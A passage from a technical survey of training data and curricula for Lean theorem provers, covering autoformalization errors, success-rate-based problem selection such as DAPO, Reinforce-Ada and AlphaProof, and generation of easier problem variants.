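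The rule misses duplicates when two forum users post the same problem in different words. It can also discard the better translation. If a corpus contained both the natural-number and the integer version of the identity above, keeping one at random would lose the true version half the time. It therefore makes sense to remove duplicates only after running the other tests.

AlphaProof's formalizer turned about a million informal problems into about 80 million formal statements, a figure that Nature Asia also reports. With an average of about 80 versions per problem, a faithful one is more likely to be among them, but the prover also has far more statements to work through.

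| Corpus | Informal source | Formal statements | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's | About 1 million problems | About 80 million | Attempts at proof and disproof during training |
| Lean Workbook | Mainly a competition forum | About 140,000, or 89,221 with one per problem | Compilation, then a language model's judgement of faithfulness |
| Goedel-Pset | Mainly NuminaMath | About 1.64 million | Compilation, then a language model's judgement of faithfulness |

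Lin and colleagues released Goedel-Pset, the third corpus, in 2025. The sizes of Goedel-Pset and Lean Workbook are counts of the statements that passed the filters, including any that have no proof.

### A hand check of Lean Workbook

Dong and Ma trained a prover on Lean Workbook, and it proved 28.5% of the statements at least once during training. To estimate how many of the rest were provable, they examined a random sample of 20 by hand. They judged 16 to be faithful translations but only 7 to be provable.

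All seven provable statements were among the 16 faithful ones, so the other nine were accurate translations of something false or incomplete. One of these nine is the statement that a square complex matrix A must be zero if the product of A and its transpose is zero. The matrix with rows (1, i) and (0, 0) is a counterexample, because 1·1 + i·i = 0. The statement is true for real matrices, and the mistake was already in the original text.

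Others among the nine lack an assumption that a human reader would have supplied. One says that if x + y + z = 3, then

x² + y² + z² + 3 ≤ 2(1/x² + 1/y² + 1/z²).

The person who posted it presumably meant positive numbers, but neither the post nor the translation includes that condition. Dong and Ma object that the case x = 0 is undefined, but Lean sets 1/0 to 0 so that division always returns a number. The Lean statement is therefore false when x = 0 and y = z = 3/2, because the left side is 7.5 and the right side is about 1.8.

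Dong and Ma marked 13 statements unprovable but judged only four of them unfaithful. A faithfulness judge that always agreed with them would therefore have left the other nine in the corpus. Trying to prove each statement's negation might have removed more of the 13, since several of the counterexamples consist of only a few small numbers.

If 7 in 20 of the unproved statements are provable, the highest share of Lean Workbook that any prover could reach is about

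0.285 + 0.715 × 0.35 = 0.535,

or 53.5%. A sample of 20 is small, and Dong and Ma give a 95% confidence interval from 38.7% to 68.5%. The 28.5% that their model proved would then be somewhere between about two fifths and three quarters of everything provable.

The true ceiling may be lower, because two of the seven statements marked provable appear to be false as printed. One is that n/(n!)^(1/n) < (1 + 1/n)^n for every positive integer n. Because n is a natural number, Lean rounds the exponent 1/n down to 0 when n is at least 2, and the left side becomes n. For n = 3, the inequality would then require 3 to be less than about 2.37. The other is that if a and b are different natural numbers and a + b divides a² + b², then ab + 4 is at most the fourth power of their greatest common divisor. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy the assumptions, but the conclusion becomes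 4 ≤ 1. If only five of the 20 statements are provable, the estimate falls from 53.5% to about 46%. Both errors are easy to miss, even for someone checking whether each statement is true.

### A model-based filter on Goedel-Pset

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used a language model to do a similar check on a larger sample. To get a fixed set of hard problems from Goedel-Pset, they first removed every problem that Dong and Ma's prover solved in more than half of eight attempts. Then they ran a stronger prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview, eight times on each remaining problem and eight times on its negation. They dropped any problem that it proved more than twice or whose negation it proved at least once.

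They drew 5,000 problems at random from what was left and used GPT-5 mini to label each one solvable, unsolvable or unknown. They removed the 1,677 labeled unsolvable, about a third of the sample, which left 3,323.

That share is not an error rate for Goedel-Pset as a whole, because the filtering changed the mix of statements. Removing the easy problems took out many provable statements, which raised the proportion of bad ones, while removing the disproved problems lowered it. But a capable prover had tried and failed eight times to disprove each of the 1,677, so if GPT-5 mini's labels are roughly right, a negation test can miss many bad statements.

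A label from a language model is also weaker evidence than a disproof, because no checker confirms it. The filter may have discarded hard problems that do have proofs, and it kept the problems that the model labelled unknown. It also did not test faithfulness, since the prompt contained only the Lean statement, not the informal original. The prompt instructed the model to count a statement with contradictory assumptions as solvable. Bailey and colleagues had probably already removed statements with obvious contradictions, since these are easy to prove, but statements with well-hidden contradictions could remain.

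### When unfaithful statements are still useful

A formal statement may not need to be faithful to its informal original to be useful for training. If it has a proof, the prover can practise on it, and the checker will reward only correct reasoning about the statement as written. The random polynomials and dynamical systems used in backward generation didn't represent problems anyone had in mind either. A formalizer that changes a constant or drops an unnecessary assumption produces a similar problem, which may be just as instructive as the original.

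The AlphaProof team considered imperfect translations useful for training. *DeepMind’s latest*, a press article, quotes Hubert as saying "There are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations". One way is to train on false statements too, because the checker can verify a disproof and the model can learn from it. After training on its imperfect corpus, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, working from formal versions that people had written. So learning from many flawed statements didn't prevent it from proving faithful ones. We can't tell from this result how much, if at all, the flaws weakened AlphaProof, because a cleaner corpus might have produced a stronger prover.

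The argument fails for false statements in a system that attempts only proofs, because every attempt to prove them is wasted. In an experiment with Isabelle, another proof assistant, Dong and Ma counted 131 correct proofs in 2.5 million attempts at unproved Lean Workbook statements. The model had proved about 11.4% of the corpus by then. If 53.5% of the corpus was provable, another 42.1% remained to be proved and 46.5% was unprovable, so a little over half of those attempts could never have succeeded. This estimate is rough, partly because a language model had translated the statements from Lean to Isabelle and may have added errors. But even if a filter had removed every unprovable statement, only about 1 in 9,000 attempts would have succeeded. False statements roughly doubled the number of attempts needed for each success, and most of the remaining failures came from the difficulty of the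 true statements.

Mistranslated statements that are provable can do a different kind of harm if the easiest proof exploits the translation error. The inequality that follows from `Nat.zero_le` is fairly harmless, because the model will soon prove it on every attempt, and comparing a group of attempts will then give no training signal. A vacuous statement is worse if the contradiction in its assumptions takes some work to find. The model succeeds on it occasionally, so it looks like a problem of useful difficulty, and each success makes the model more likely to search for contradictions on other problems. That search can't succeed on a faithful problem with consistent assumptions. It's unclear how common this is, because Dong and Ma examined only statements that their model had failed to prove, which excluded any vacuous statements it had proved.

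Translation errors matter most when the statements serve as a test. False statements lower the highest possible score, and trivial ones raise the score of a model that never solved the original problem. Even after filtering, Bailey and colleagues had 1,346 problems, two fifths of their set, that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Some of these are hard and some may be impossible, but the solve rate doesn't show which. An error is even more serious when there is a single target theorem. As Zhang and colleagues point out, if the formal target is wrong, all the work on the lemmas beneath it is wasted, even though Lean accepts every proof.

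## Choosing problems by the model's current success rate

Choosing well from a large pool of problems saves attempts, but it requires a rough idea of which ones the model currently solves some of the time. The oldest approach is to have the model try every problem, which requires no such knowledge in advance.

### Mixed difficulty without an order

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran expert iteration on Lean statements of mixed difficulty, without specifying the order in which the model should try them. To control difficulty, they wrote a generator that combines well-known inequalities such as Cauchy–Schwarz into new ones. One setting, from 0 to 6, controls how deeply the inequalities are nested, and another, from 0 to 7, controls how complicated the expressions inside them are. They generated 100 statements without proofs for each of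 the 56 combinations of settings. They supplied proofs only for 100 separate easy inequalities, to get the model started.

In each round, the model searched once for a proof of each statement and of each of about 25,000 theorems from Lean's library, then trained on the proofs it found. It eventually proved 6 of the 800 statements at the deepest level of nesting. A control model that kept searching but never retrained proved none of them. Training on each round's new proofs probably enabled the model to prove slightly harder statements in the next round, and so to work through the levels in order even though nobody had sorted the statements.

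Six out of 800 is a small number, and the method uses as much computation on useless statements as on useful ones. Polu and colleagues also formalized 327 competition exercises by hand, and the model proved only 100 of them. They suspected that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, adding the exercises and the inequalities to the library theorems raised the share of test problems solved in one attempt from 27.2% to 29.6%. The full run took about 2,000 GPU-days. *Goedel-Prover* (2025), a later Lean prover, also used expert iteration but added its training statements gradually over the first few rounds.

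### A pool of 10,000 problems

To illustrate how much computation a trainer could save by choosing problems, suppose the model makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems. A problem's eight attempts are useful only if they are mixed, with at least one success and one failure.

| Problems | Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Expected mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
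| 2,000 | 0.01 | 7.7% | 155 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 94.2% | 942 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 7.7% | 77 |

One pass through the pool takes 80,000 attempts and produces about 1,174 mixed groups, or 11.7% of all groups. The other 88% contribute nothing under GRPO. A trainer who knew the success rates could get most of the mixed groups from the 1,000 problems with a success rate of 0.3, but the 2,000 problems at 0.01 are the ones that would extend what the model can do.

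### Fixed success-rate bands

The simplest method is to measure the model's success rate on every problem once, before training, and keep the problems whose rate falls within a band. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) had the untrained model attempt each problem 16 times. They kept the problems it solved one to six times, dropping those it never solved and those with a success rate above 0.375.

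On the example pool, this test takes 160,000 attempts and keeps about 1,118 problems, 821 with a success rate of 0.3 and 297 with a success rate of 0.01. The share of mixed groups in later passes rises from 11.7% to 71%. But the filter also removes about 1,700 hard problems that the model could have solved with more attempts. A stricter band that Xiong and colleagues cite, two to five successes in eight attempts, would keep only about five of the 2,000 problems with a success rate of 0.01.

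The selection of problems within the band also goes out of date as the model trains. A problem with a success rate of 0.3 may reach 0.95 a few hundred updates later, and a discarded problem may become solvable. Xiong and colleagues used a filtered pool in all their comparisons, so their results don't show how much the band helped.

### Discarding groups that are all right or all wrong

*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tests problems during training instead. The trainer draws problems at random and has the model attempt each one the same number of times. It leaves out of the batch any problem whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing until the batch is full of problems with mixed results.

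Filling a batch with 512 mixed groups from the example pool takes about 4,360 problems and 34,900 attempts. Roughly 411 of the groups come from the problems with a success rate of 0.3, 67 from those at 0.01 and 34 from those at 0.99. Without discarding unmixed groups, 512 problems would take 4,096 attempts and produce about 60 mixed groups.

The discarded groups had no gradient, so removing them doesn't by itself change what the model learns from a given set of attempts. It keeps the number of mixed groups behind each update constant. Otherwise, that number would fall as the model masters more problems, and the updates would become noisier.

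DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 problems with 16 attempts each. It made five changes to GRPO, one after another, ending with the discarding rule. Plain GRPO averaged 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. The first four changes raised the score to 42%, and the discarding rule raised it to 50%. Because DAPO tested only one order, we can't tell whether the rule would have added eight points without the other changes. DAPO reports that the rule hardly changed total training time, partly because the model needed fewer updates and partly because a batch has to wait for its longest answers anyway.

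Other results are less favourable. Xiong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to an average accuracy of 45.9% with DAPO and 45.3% with GRPO. Their pool had already been through the success-rate filter, which may have left less for DAPO to discard. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports more computation and no gain in accuracy with groups of eight. It may have tested a different rule, though, because it describes discarding individual attempts, sometimes all the correct ones, whereas DAPO discards only whole groups.

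### More attempts on hard problems

DAPO makes the same number of attempts at every problem it draws, so it usually discards the hard ones. On a sample of the problems Xiong and colleagues used, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 26.5% of single attempts but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Many groups in which every attempt fails therefore come from problems the model can sometimes solve.

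Reinforce-Ada makes more attempts at problems the model rarely solves. The idea is to maximize the average of log p instead of the average of p, where p is the success rate on a problem. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so a small improvement at p = 0.01 counts 30 times as much as the same improvement at p = 0.3. Stopping after a fixed number of successes gives hard problems this extra weight without needing to know p, because the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 100 at p = 0.01 and about 3 at p = 0.3. Multiplying the gradient by 1/p wouldn't be enough, because a group of attempts with no successes gives no gradient to multiply.

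In practice, the model attempts problems in rounds. After each round, it stops attempting any problem that has enough successes and enough failures, and keeps attempting the rest up to a limit. The trainer then picks a small group of attempts at each problem for the update, half right and half wrong if possible, and compares the reward of each with the average for all attempts at that problem.

If attempts are made in rounds of eight, with a limit of 32 per problem, and a problem leaves once it has one success and one failure, the example pool gives about 1,825 mixed groups. The problems at 0.01 contribute 550 of them, up from 155. The total rises to about 286,000 attempts, of which 192,000 go to the 6,000 problems that the model can't solve at all. The initial filter that Xiong and colleagues used is therefore important to the method, because it removes most such problems before they use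 up the extra attempts.

They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four sets of mathematics problems, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 8 | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.3% |
| Reinforce-Ada | about 8–10 on average, up to 32 | 47.6% |

The fairest comparison is probably with GRPO at eight attempts, which Reinforce-Ada beat by 1.5 percentage points. On three other models, Reinforce-Ada beat GRPO by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but it also made more attempts. Each update of the smallest model took 290 seconds with Reinforce-Ada and 102 seconds with GRPO at four attempts. The overhead was smaller for a seven-billion-parameter model, at 375 seconds compared with 236.

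A version that stopped sampling based only on successes did worse, averaging 46.1% on the smallest model. Late in training most attempts succeed, so this version stops early and collects few failures to compare with the successes. The balanced version continues sampling to collect failures, and its compute use started rising again about halfway through the run.

Another way to learn more from hard problems is to give their successes more weight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies DAPO to give rare correct answers a larger advantage, in fewer than 30 lines of code. This strengthens the training signal from the correct answers DAPO finds, but doesn't find more of them.

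### Predicting success rates before making attempts

All these methods have to attempt a problem to find out whether it is useful. A trainer can avoid some of that cost by predicting the success rate from earlier results. Xiong and colleagues do this in a second version of their method, which keeps running counts for each problem and gradually reduces the weight of old attempts. After n new attempts with k successes, the counts become

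total = λ · (old total) + n, successes = λ · (old successes) + k,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The estimated success rate is

(successes + α) / (total + α + β),

where α and β are small positive constants that keep the estimate above zero. Suppose λ is 0.5, α and β are both 1, and the model solved a problem four times out of eight in the last pass but never in this one. The counts are then 12 attempts and 2 successes, and the estimate is 3/14, or about 0.21. The latest eight attempts alone would have given zero, and a simple filter would have dropped the problem.

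This version makes attempts at each problem in proportion to one over the square root of its estimated success rate. Within set limits, a problem at 0.01 therefore gets about five and a half times as many attempts as one at 0.3. The smallest model averaged 46.5% with this version, less than with the balanced version, but each update took 128 seconds instead of 290.

Running counts provide no estimate for a problem the model has never tried. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a small second model to predict success rates from recent results on other problems. The trainer draws a large set of candidates, predicts the success rate of each, and gives the main model only those whose predicted rates are closest to a target, typically 0.5.

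With perfect predictions, this method would choose the 1,000 problems at 0.3 from the example pool and get 942 mixed groups from 8,000 attempts. But it would choose none at 0.01 until it had run out of problems closer to 0.5. Even then, it would rank them no higher than the mastered problems, because 0.01 and 0.99 are equally far from 0.5. The unsolvable problems are only slightly further away, so a tiny prediction error would be enough to make the method choose them too.

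Predictions of the success rate also lag behind the model as it trains. Wen and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the prediction error. The first part comes from having results on only a few problems, and shrinks as results accumulate. The second comes from training the predictor on results from before the latest update, and no amount of old data removes it. They therefore train the predictor to forecast the next step's results from the current step's. They report more reliable difficulty estimates and better final performance in both language-model training and simulated control tasks.

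The differences between these methods are easiest to see on the example pool.

| Method | Attempts | Mixed groups | Mixed groups from problems at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, with or without discarding | 80,000 | 1,174 | 155 |
| Fixed band | 160,000 once, then 8,900 per pass | 797 per pass | 23 per pass |
| Extra attempts, up to 32 | 286,000 | 1,825 | 550 |
| Perfect prediction, target 0.5 | 8,000 | 942 | 0 |

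A mixed group contains both successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The methods that get mixed groups with little compute get them from problems of medium difficulty. Only making extra attempts at each problem produces mixed groups on many of the hard ones, and this takes a lot of compute as long as the pool contains thousands of impossible problems.

### Numerical answers and formal proofs

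The gains reported for DAPO and Reinforce-Ada come from mathematics problems whose answers a program compares with a reference. This check can accept bad reasoning. For example, the DAPO team rewrote their problems so that every answer is a whole number. One original answer was 11 − 2√6, and the new version asks for k + m + n, where the original answer has the form k − m√n. The correct result is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19, but a model that wrongly arrived at 11 − 6√2 would also answer 19 and get the full reward.

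A success rate measured this way includes lucky answers, which matter most on hard problems, where real successes are rare. Some of the increase from 26.5% to 81.3% over 256 attempts may also come from luck. Lean checks the whole proof, not just its conclusion, so a single success on a formal problem is stronger evidence that the model can solve it. The arithmetic of mixed groups is the same in both settings, but the gains in accuracy may not carry over to formal proof, where the pool can also contain many false statements.

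### Generators with adjustable difficulty

When problems come from a generator, the trainer can make harder ones instead of discarding those the model has mastered. A simple rule is to generate problems at several neighbouring levels of difficulty and add a higher level once the model succeeds on, say, 90% of attempts at the current highest one. RLVE, a system published in 2025, applies this kind of adjustment to a large collection of problem generators with automatic checkers.

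Polu and colleagues kept their generator's settings fixed, but their results show how an adjustable version might work. Nesting depth affected difficulty much more than expression complexity did, so a rule that raised only complexity might keep producing easy problems that look harder. The trainer therefore has to keep measuring success rates at each level instead of assuming that a higher setting is harder.

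In the example pool, a generator could replace the 1,000 problems with a success rate of 0.99 with harder ones of the same type. It couldn't do this for a problem collected from a competition, because such a problem has no difficulty setting.

### How AlphaProof divides its attempts

AlphaProof was trained on problems sampled from about 80 million formal statements, many of them false. In the training settings that Hubert and colleagues published, each statement's sampling weight depends on its status.

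| Status | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 1.0 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The settings don't define these labels. Presumably, an interesting statement is one the system proves on some attempts but not others, and a fully proved statement is one it now proves reliably.

On that reading, suppose the system has correctly labelled the 1,000 problems at 0.3 in the example pool as interesting, the 1,000 at 0.99 as fully proved, and the other 8,000 as undecided. About 56% of the attempts then go to the problems at 0.3, 11% to those at 0.01, and 33% to the 6,000 the system can't prove. The problems at 0.99 get about one attempt in 1,800. If half of the 6,000 are false and the system disproves them all, the weight of the disproved statements drops to zero. The share for the problems at 0.01 then rises to 13%, and the remaining 3,000 that the system can't prove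 get 20%.

AlphaProof apparently uses half its attempts to try to disprove statements, which leaves only half for proving the true ones. How worthwhile this is depends on how many statements are false and how easily the system can disprove them.

The system also searches longer after each failure. A search starts with a budget of 250 simulations, which are steps in exploring possible proofs, and each failure multiplies the budget by 1.17, up to 16,000. The budget is about 1,200 after ten failures and reaches the limit after 27. A longer search can raise the success rate of each attempt because it may find a proof that a shorter search could never reach, whereas Reinforce-Ada makes more attempts at the same success rate.

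Unlike the experiments on numerical answers, these settings come from AlphaProof, which proves formal theorems. The published settings don't include a comparison with any other way of dividing the attempts, so AlphaProof's success doesn't show how much this division contributed.

### Misleading estimates from few attempts

If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.01, it will fail all eight of eight attempts 92% of the time. In the example pool, the model would fail all eight attempts on about 7,900 problems, of which about 1,900 are solvable. A trainer who permanently dropped all of these would lose nearly two thirds of the 3,000 problems with success rates of 0.01 or 0.3.

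Some problems also look easier than they are. About 347 problems in the pool would have exactly one success in eight attempts, an estimated success rate of 0.125. Around 149 of them have a true success rate of 0.01, so the next eight attempts at any one of these will almost always all fail. If success rates near the bottom of a band fall when the trainer retests the same problems without further training, the filter has been selecting lucky results.

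Success rates estimated from fewer attempts are less reliable. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested candidate tasks for AI agents five times each. They note that changing one outcome moves the success rate by 20 percentage points, so they treat their thresholds as a rough quality check. Running counts help because they combine results from several passes, although old results become less relevant as the model changes.

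### Forgetting easy problems and rare solutions

A model may lose the ability to solve problems that it no longer practises. A fixed filter can't detect this, because it never returns to the problems it removed. DAPO can detect it because it still draws mastered problems and discards them only if every attempt succeeds. If the model's success rate on a problem falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures rises from 7.7% to 57%, and the problem comes back into training. AlphaProof gives proved statements a weight of 0.001, so the model still practises them, but very little.

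Polu and colleagues used a different safeguard, restarting from the same base model in each round and training it on the proofs collected in all rounds so far. Proofs of easy statements therefore stayed in the training data even if the latest model could no longer find them.

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, measure forgetting directly. Their method shows the model its own earlier attempts and asks for a new solution, mostly on problems of medium difficulty. If the model starts failing after seeing a correct attempt, the trainer shows it more correct attempts and fewer failed ones. Their model averaged 64.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for GRPO with the same number of attempts per update. Most of the method concerns learning from mistakes, so this gain is little evidence of how well the remedy for forgetting works alone.

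A model can also keep solving a problem but lose every way of solving it except the most common one. A sign of this is that the success rate on single attempts rises while the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts falls. Plyusov and colleagues saw this pattern on the 2025 AIME when they increased GRPO's group size from two to eight. They also simulated a model choosing among 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. With medium-sized groups, the total probability of a correct action rose quickly, but most of the correct actions became less likely than at the start.

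Choosing only mixed groups doesn't prevent this, and may speed it up by making more of the groups produce an update. Plyusov and colleagues multiply the advantages in each group by

(1 − X/K)^γ,

where X is the number of successes in K attempts and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 1 and K = 8, a group with one success keeps 7/8 of its weight, while one with seven successes keeps only 1/8. Added to DAPO, the factor raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.3% to 72.5%. These results also come from problems with numerical answers. A prover that finds only one proof of a training theorem may still lack the method it needs for another theorem, but none of these experiments tested that.

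### Effort spent on false statements

Any method that gives more attempts to problems with low success rates will also give many attempts to false ones. AlphaProof runs about 100,000 simulations on a statement it can neither prove nor disprove before the statement's search budget reaches the limit, and each later search can use 16,000 more. A warning sign is that statements with no proof or disproof take up a growing share of the computation while the number of first-time proofs falls.

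The trainer can limit the effort spent on formal statements that remain undecided after attempts to prove and disprove them. Problems with numerical answers have no negation to prove. The corresponding fault is a wrong reference answer, which makes the checker reject every correct solution. If most of the model's attempts agree on an answer that the checker rejects, someone should check the reference answer before the model makes more attempts.

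A low limit on effort also ends attempts to prove true statements that are merely hard. The model may become able to prove them after training on other problems, as happened with the six deeply nested inequalities, so they are worth retrying occasionally. But retrying works only if the pool happens to contain problems that lead up to them.

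## Creating easier problems related to one the model cannot solve

If a pool has no problems that lead up to a hard one, a trainer can create them. The system starts from a *target problem*, one that the model currently fails on every attempt, and writes easier problems that rely on some of the same ideas. It then trains the model on these problems with the aim of enabling it to solve the target.

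Suppose the target is to prove that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ ≥ abc(a + b + c).

This follows from using a simpler inequality twice:

x² + y² + z² ≥ xy + yz + zx.

The simpler inequality is true because its left side minus its right side is half of (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)². Substituting a², b² and c² for x, y and z gives a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ ≥ a²b² + b²c² + c²a². Substituting ab, bc and ca gives a²b² + b²c² + c²a² ≥ abc(a + b + c). A model that had practised the simpler inequality might well find this proof, but the system has to come up with the simpler inequality without knowing the proof.

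### Trying to learn from failed attempts alone

New problems would be unnecessary if a better training method let a model learn from its failed attempts at the target problem. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle in which ten paths, each ten points long, lead out from a central point. The model reads a list of the links and has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. A model that picked a path at random and followed it correctly would be right one time in ten. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was never right, so it presumably couldn't yet follow a path to its end.

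They tried four training methods. One was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it learned nothing because every reward was zero. Another, VinePPO, gives credit to each step of an attempt:

credit for a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step),

where V is the share of fresh continuations from that point that reach the right answer. This looks like a denser signal, but if every continuation fails, the credit is 0 − 0 = 0 for every step.

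A method called Rewarding Progress uses a second model, the helper, to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helpers that already solved about 65% or 85% of the target puzzles, so about half or more of the steps received nonzero credit. The model in training still never solved a target puzzle, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model in training. The last method, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts, which is supposed to encourage variety. When nearly every attempt fails, this method puts a very large weight on making the failed answers less probable, which also led to repeated characters.

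All four methods worked on a small version of the puzzle, with three paths of three points, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. So although Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods, the failures on the target don't come from a gross error in the code. The result for VinePPO follows from the arithmetic and should hold for any problem with a success rate of zero. The result for Rewarding Progress is less general, because the credit wasn't zero and a better-matched helper might have worked.

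Adding easier puzzles to the training set worked where the other methods had failed, even with unmodified Dr. GRPO. Each kind of puzzle made up an equal share of the training set.

| Easier puzzles added | Solved the easier puzzles | Solved the target puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Five paths of two points | Yes | No |
| Two paths of five points | Yes | No |
| Five paths of five points | Yes | Yes |
| All three kinds | Yes | Yes |

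The model's written reasoning suggests why two of the mixtures failed. After practising on two paths, it often explored only two of the ten before answering. When it practised on paths of two points, the answer was a single link, so the model learned to look up that link in the list and never learned to back out of a wrong path.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, since it's hard to know in advance which one will help. This is easy for a puzzle with two size settings but would take more work for a theorem with thousands of possible related problems, most of them useless. They studied only one puzzle and one small model, and leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

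### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof generates variants of a theorem on a very large scale. Its developers call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the system trains after receiving the problem it has to solve. Hubert and colleagues prompt Gemini, Google's general language model, with that problem and some examples from a collection of 791 problem-variant pairs. The examples illustrate familiar ways of approaching a hard problem, such as simplifying it, generalizing it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. Gemini itself doesn't learn from the results.

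Setting c equal to b simplifies the inequality above to a⁴ + 2b⁴ ≥ ab²(a + 2b). Setting c to zero leaves a⁴ + b⁴ ≥ 0, which is true, but a model would learn nothing about the target from proving it. A generalization could multiply the right side by a constant k between 0 and 1. The most useful variant would be the lemma x² + y² + z² ≥ xy + yz + zx.

A program generates other variants by systematically altering the assumptions or the goal. Doubling the right side of the target, for example, would produce a false statement, because a = b = c = 1 gives 3 on the left and 6 on the right. Lean checks only that each variant is well-formed, so false ones stay in the set. AlphaProof tries to disprove these, as it does in its main training.

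The system then generates more variants from the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. It judges promise partly by how closely a variant's text resembles the target's. This is a crude guide, since the false inequality with the doubled right side looks much more like the target than the lemma does. After removing duplicates, the system has hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

Hubert and colleagues then continue training a copy of AlphaProof on the variants and the target together, until it proves the target or runs out of time. They start each search at 125 simulations and double the number after each failure, so the copy would reach the main run's limit of 16,000 after seven failures instead of 27. A quarter of the copy's training data comes from human-written proofs and the main run's samples, compared with a tenth from human-written proofs in the main run. This presumably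 helps keep the copy from losing what it learned earlier.

They measured the results on 258 past IMO problems and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The unit of computation is one TPU (a Google AI chip) running for a minute, an hour or a day.

| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
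| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each of the three problems it solved. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) entered a different system, based on Gemini, that wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

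### How much of AlphaProof's gain came from the variants

The table compares training on variants with a search that used a hundredth or a thousandth of the computation, so some of the gain might have come from the extra computation alone. On the IMO problems, search gained 10.5 percentage points when its computation increased 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, or about 4.1 points per tenfold increase. If search had kept improving at that rate, it would have solved about 52% of the problems at 50 TPU-days and 56% at 500, about two points less than training on variants in both cases. On the Putnam problems, the same calculation gives about 48% and 53%, so search would have been ahead at 50 TPU-days and behind at 500.

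Search may well have slowed down long before then, since the remaining problems get harder while the model stays the same. Hubert and colleagues say the training often solved problems that more search could not. They also report that the quality and number of the variants affected the results, which suggests that the variants helped. But a search with 500 TPU-days per problem would have been a fairer comparison.

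AlphaProof also trained on many targets at once, with all their variants in one shared pool. When it solved a target, the helpful practice may have come from variants of a different one. A shared pool of competition-style problems could therefore help even if no individual set of variants was well chosen.

The gains varied by subject. Hubert and colleagues report that 500 TPU-days of training on variants raised the share of IMO algebra problems solved from 53.1% to 72.6%, and number theory from 61.3% to 75.7%. Combinatorics rose only from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five more problems out of 77. In Putnam geometry the share fell from 39.5% to 35.0%, but that is a difference of about one problem out of 20. AlphaProof may have solved few of the combinatorics variants, or it may have solved many that didn't help. These figures cover only the target problems, so distinguishing the two explanations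 would require the success rate on the variants.

### Turning the steps of a proof sketch into problems

A lemma is more likely to be useful if it comes from a plan for proving the target. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, to think through a theorem in ordinary language and then write an outline of the proof in Lean. General models often fail to write complete Lean proofs, so the outline states each intermediate step and leaves its proof as `sorry`. For the inequality, it might be:

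```
theorem target (a b c : Real) :
    a*b*c*(a+b+c) ≤ a^4 + b^4 + c^4 := by
  have h1 : a*b*c*(a+b+c) ≤ a^2*b^2 + b^2*c^2 + c^2*a^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : a^2*b^2 + b^2*c^2 + c^2*a^2 ≤ a^4 + b^4 + c^4 := by sorry
  exact le_trans h1 h2
```

The steps `h1` and `h2` become separate problems, and the last line joins them. A smaller model with seven billion parameters tries to prove each step. If it proves them all, a program puts the proofs into the outline, and Lean checks the complete proof.

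Solving the steps of a proof separately takes far fewer attempts than solving them all at once. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the prover succeeds on each with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Even if it always chose the right plan, it would prove the whole theorem in a single attempt with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about once in 170,000 attempts. If it works on each step separately, it needs about 3.3 attempts per step on average, or about 33 for all ten.

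The sketch has to be correct, however. Proofs of inequalities like the target often use the fact that a³b + b³c + c³a ≥ abc(a + b + c) when a, b and c are positive. The target also allows negative numbers, and this step fails when a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, because the left side is −1 and the right side is 0. A sketch that used it would contain a false subgoal, so no number of attempts would complete the proof, even though the target is true.

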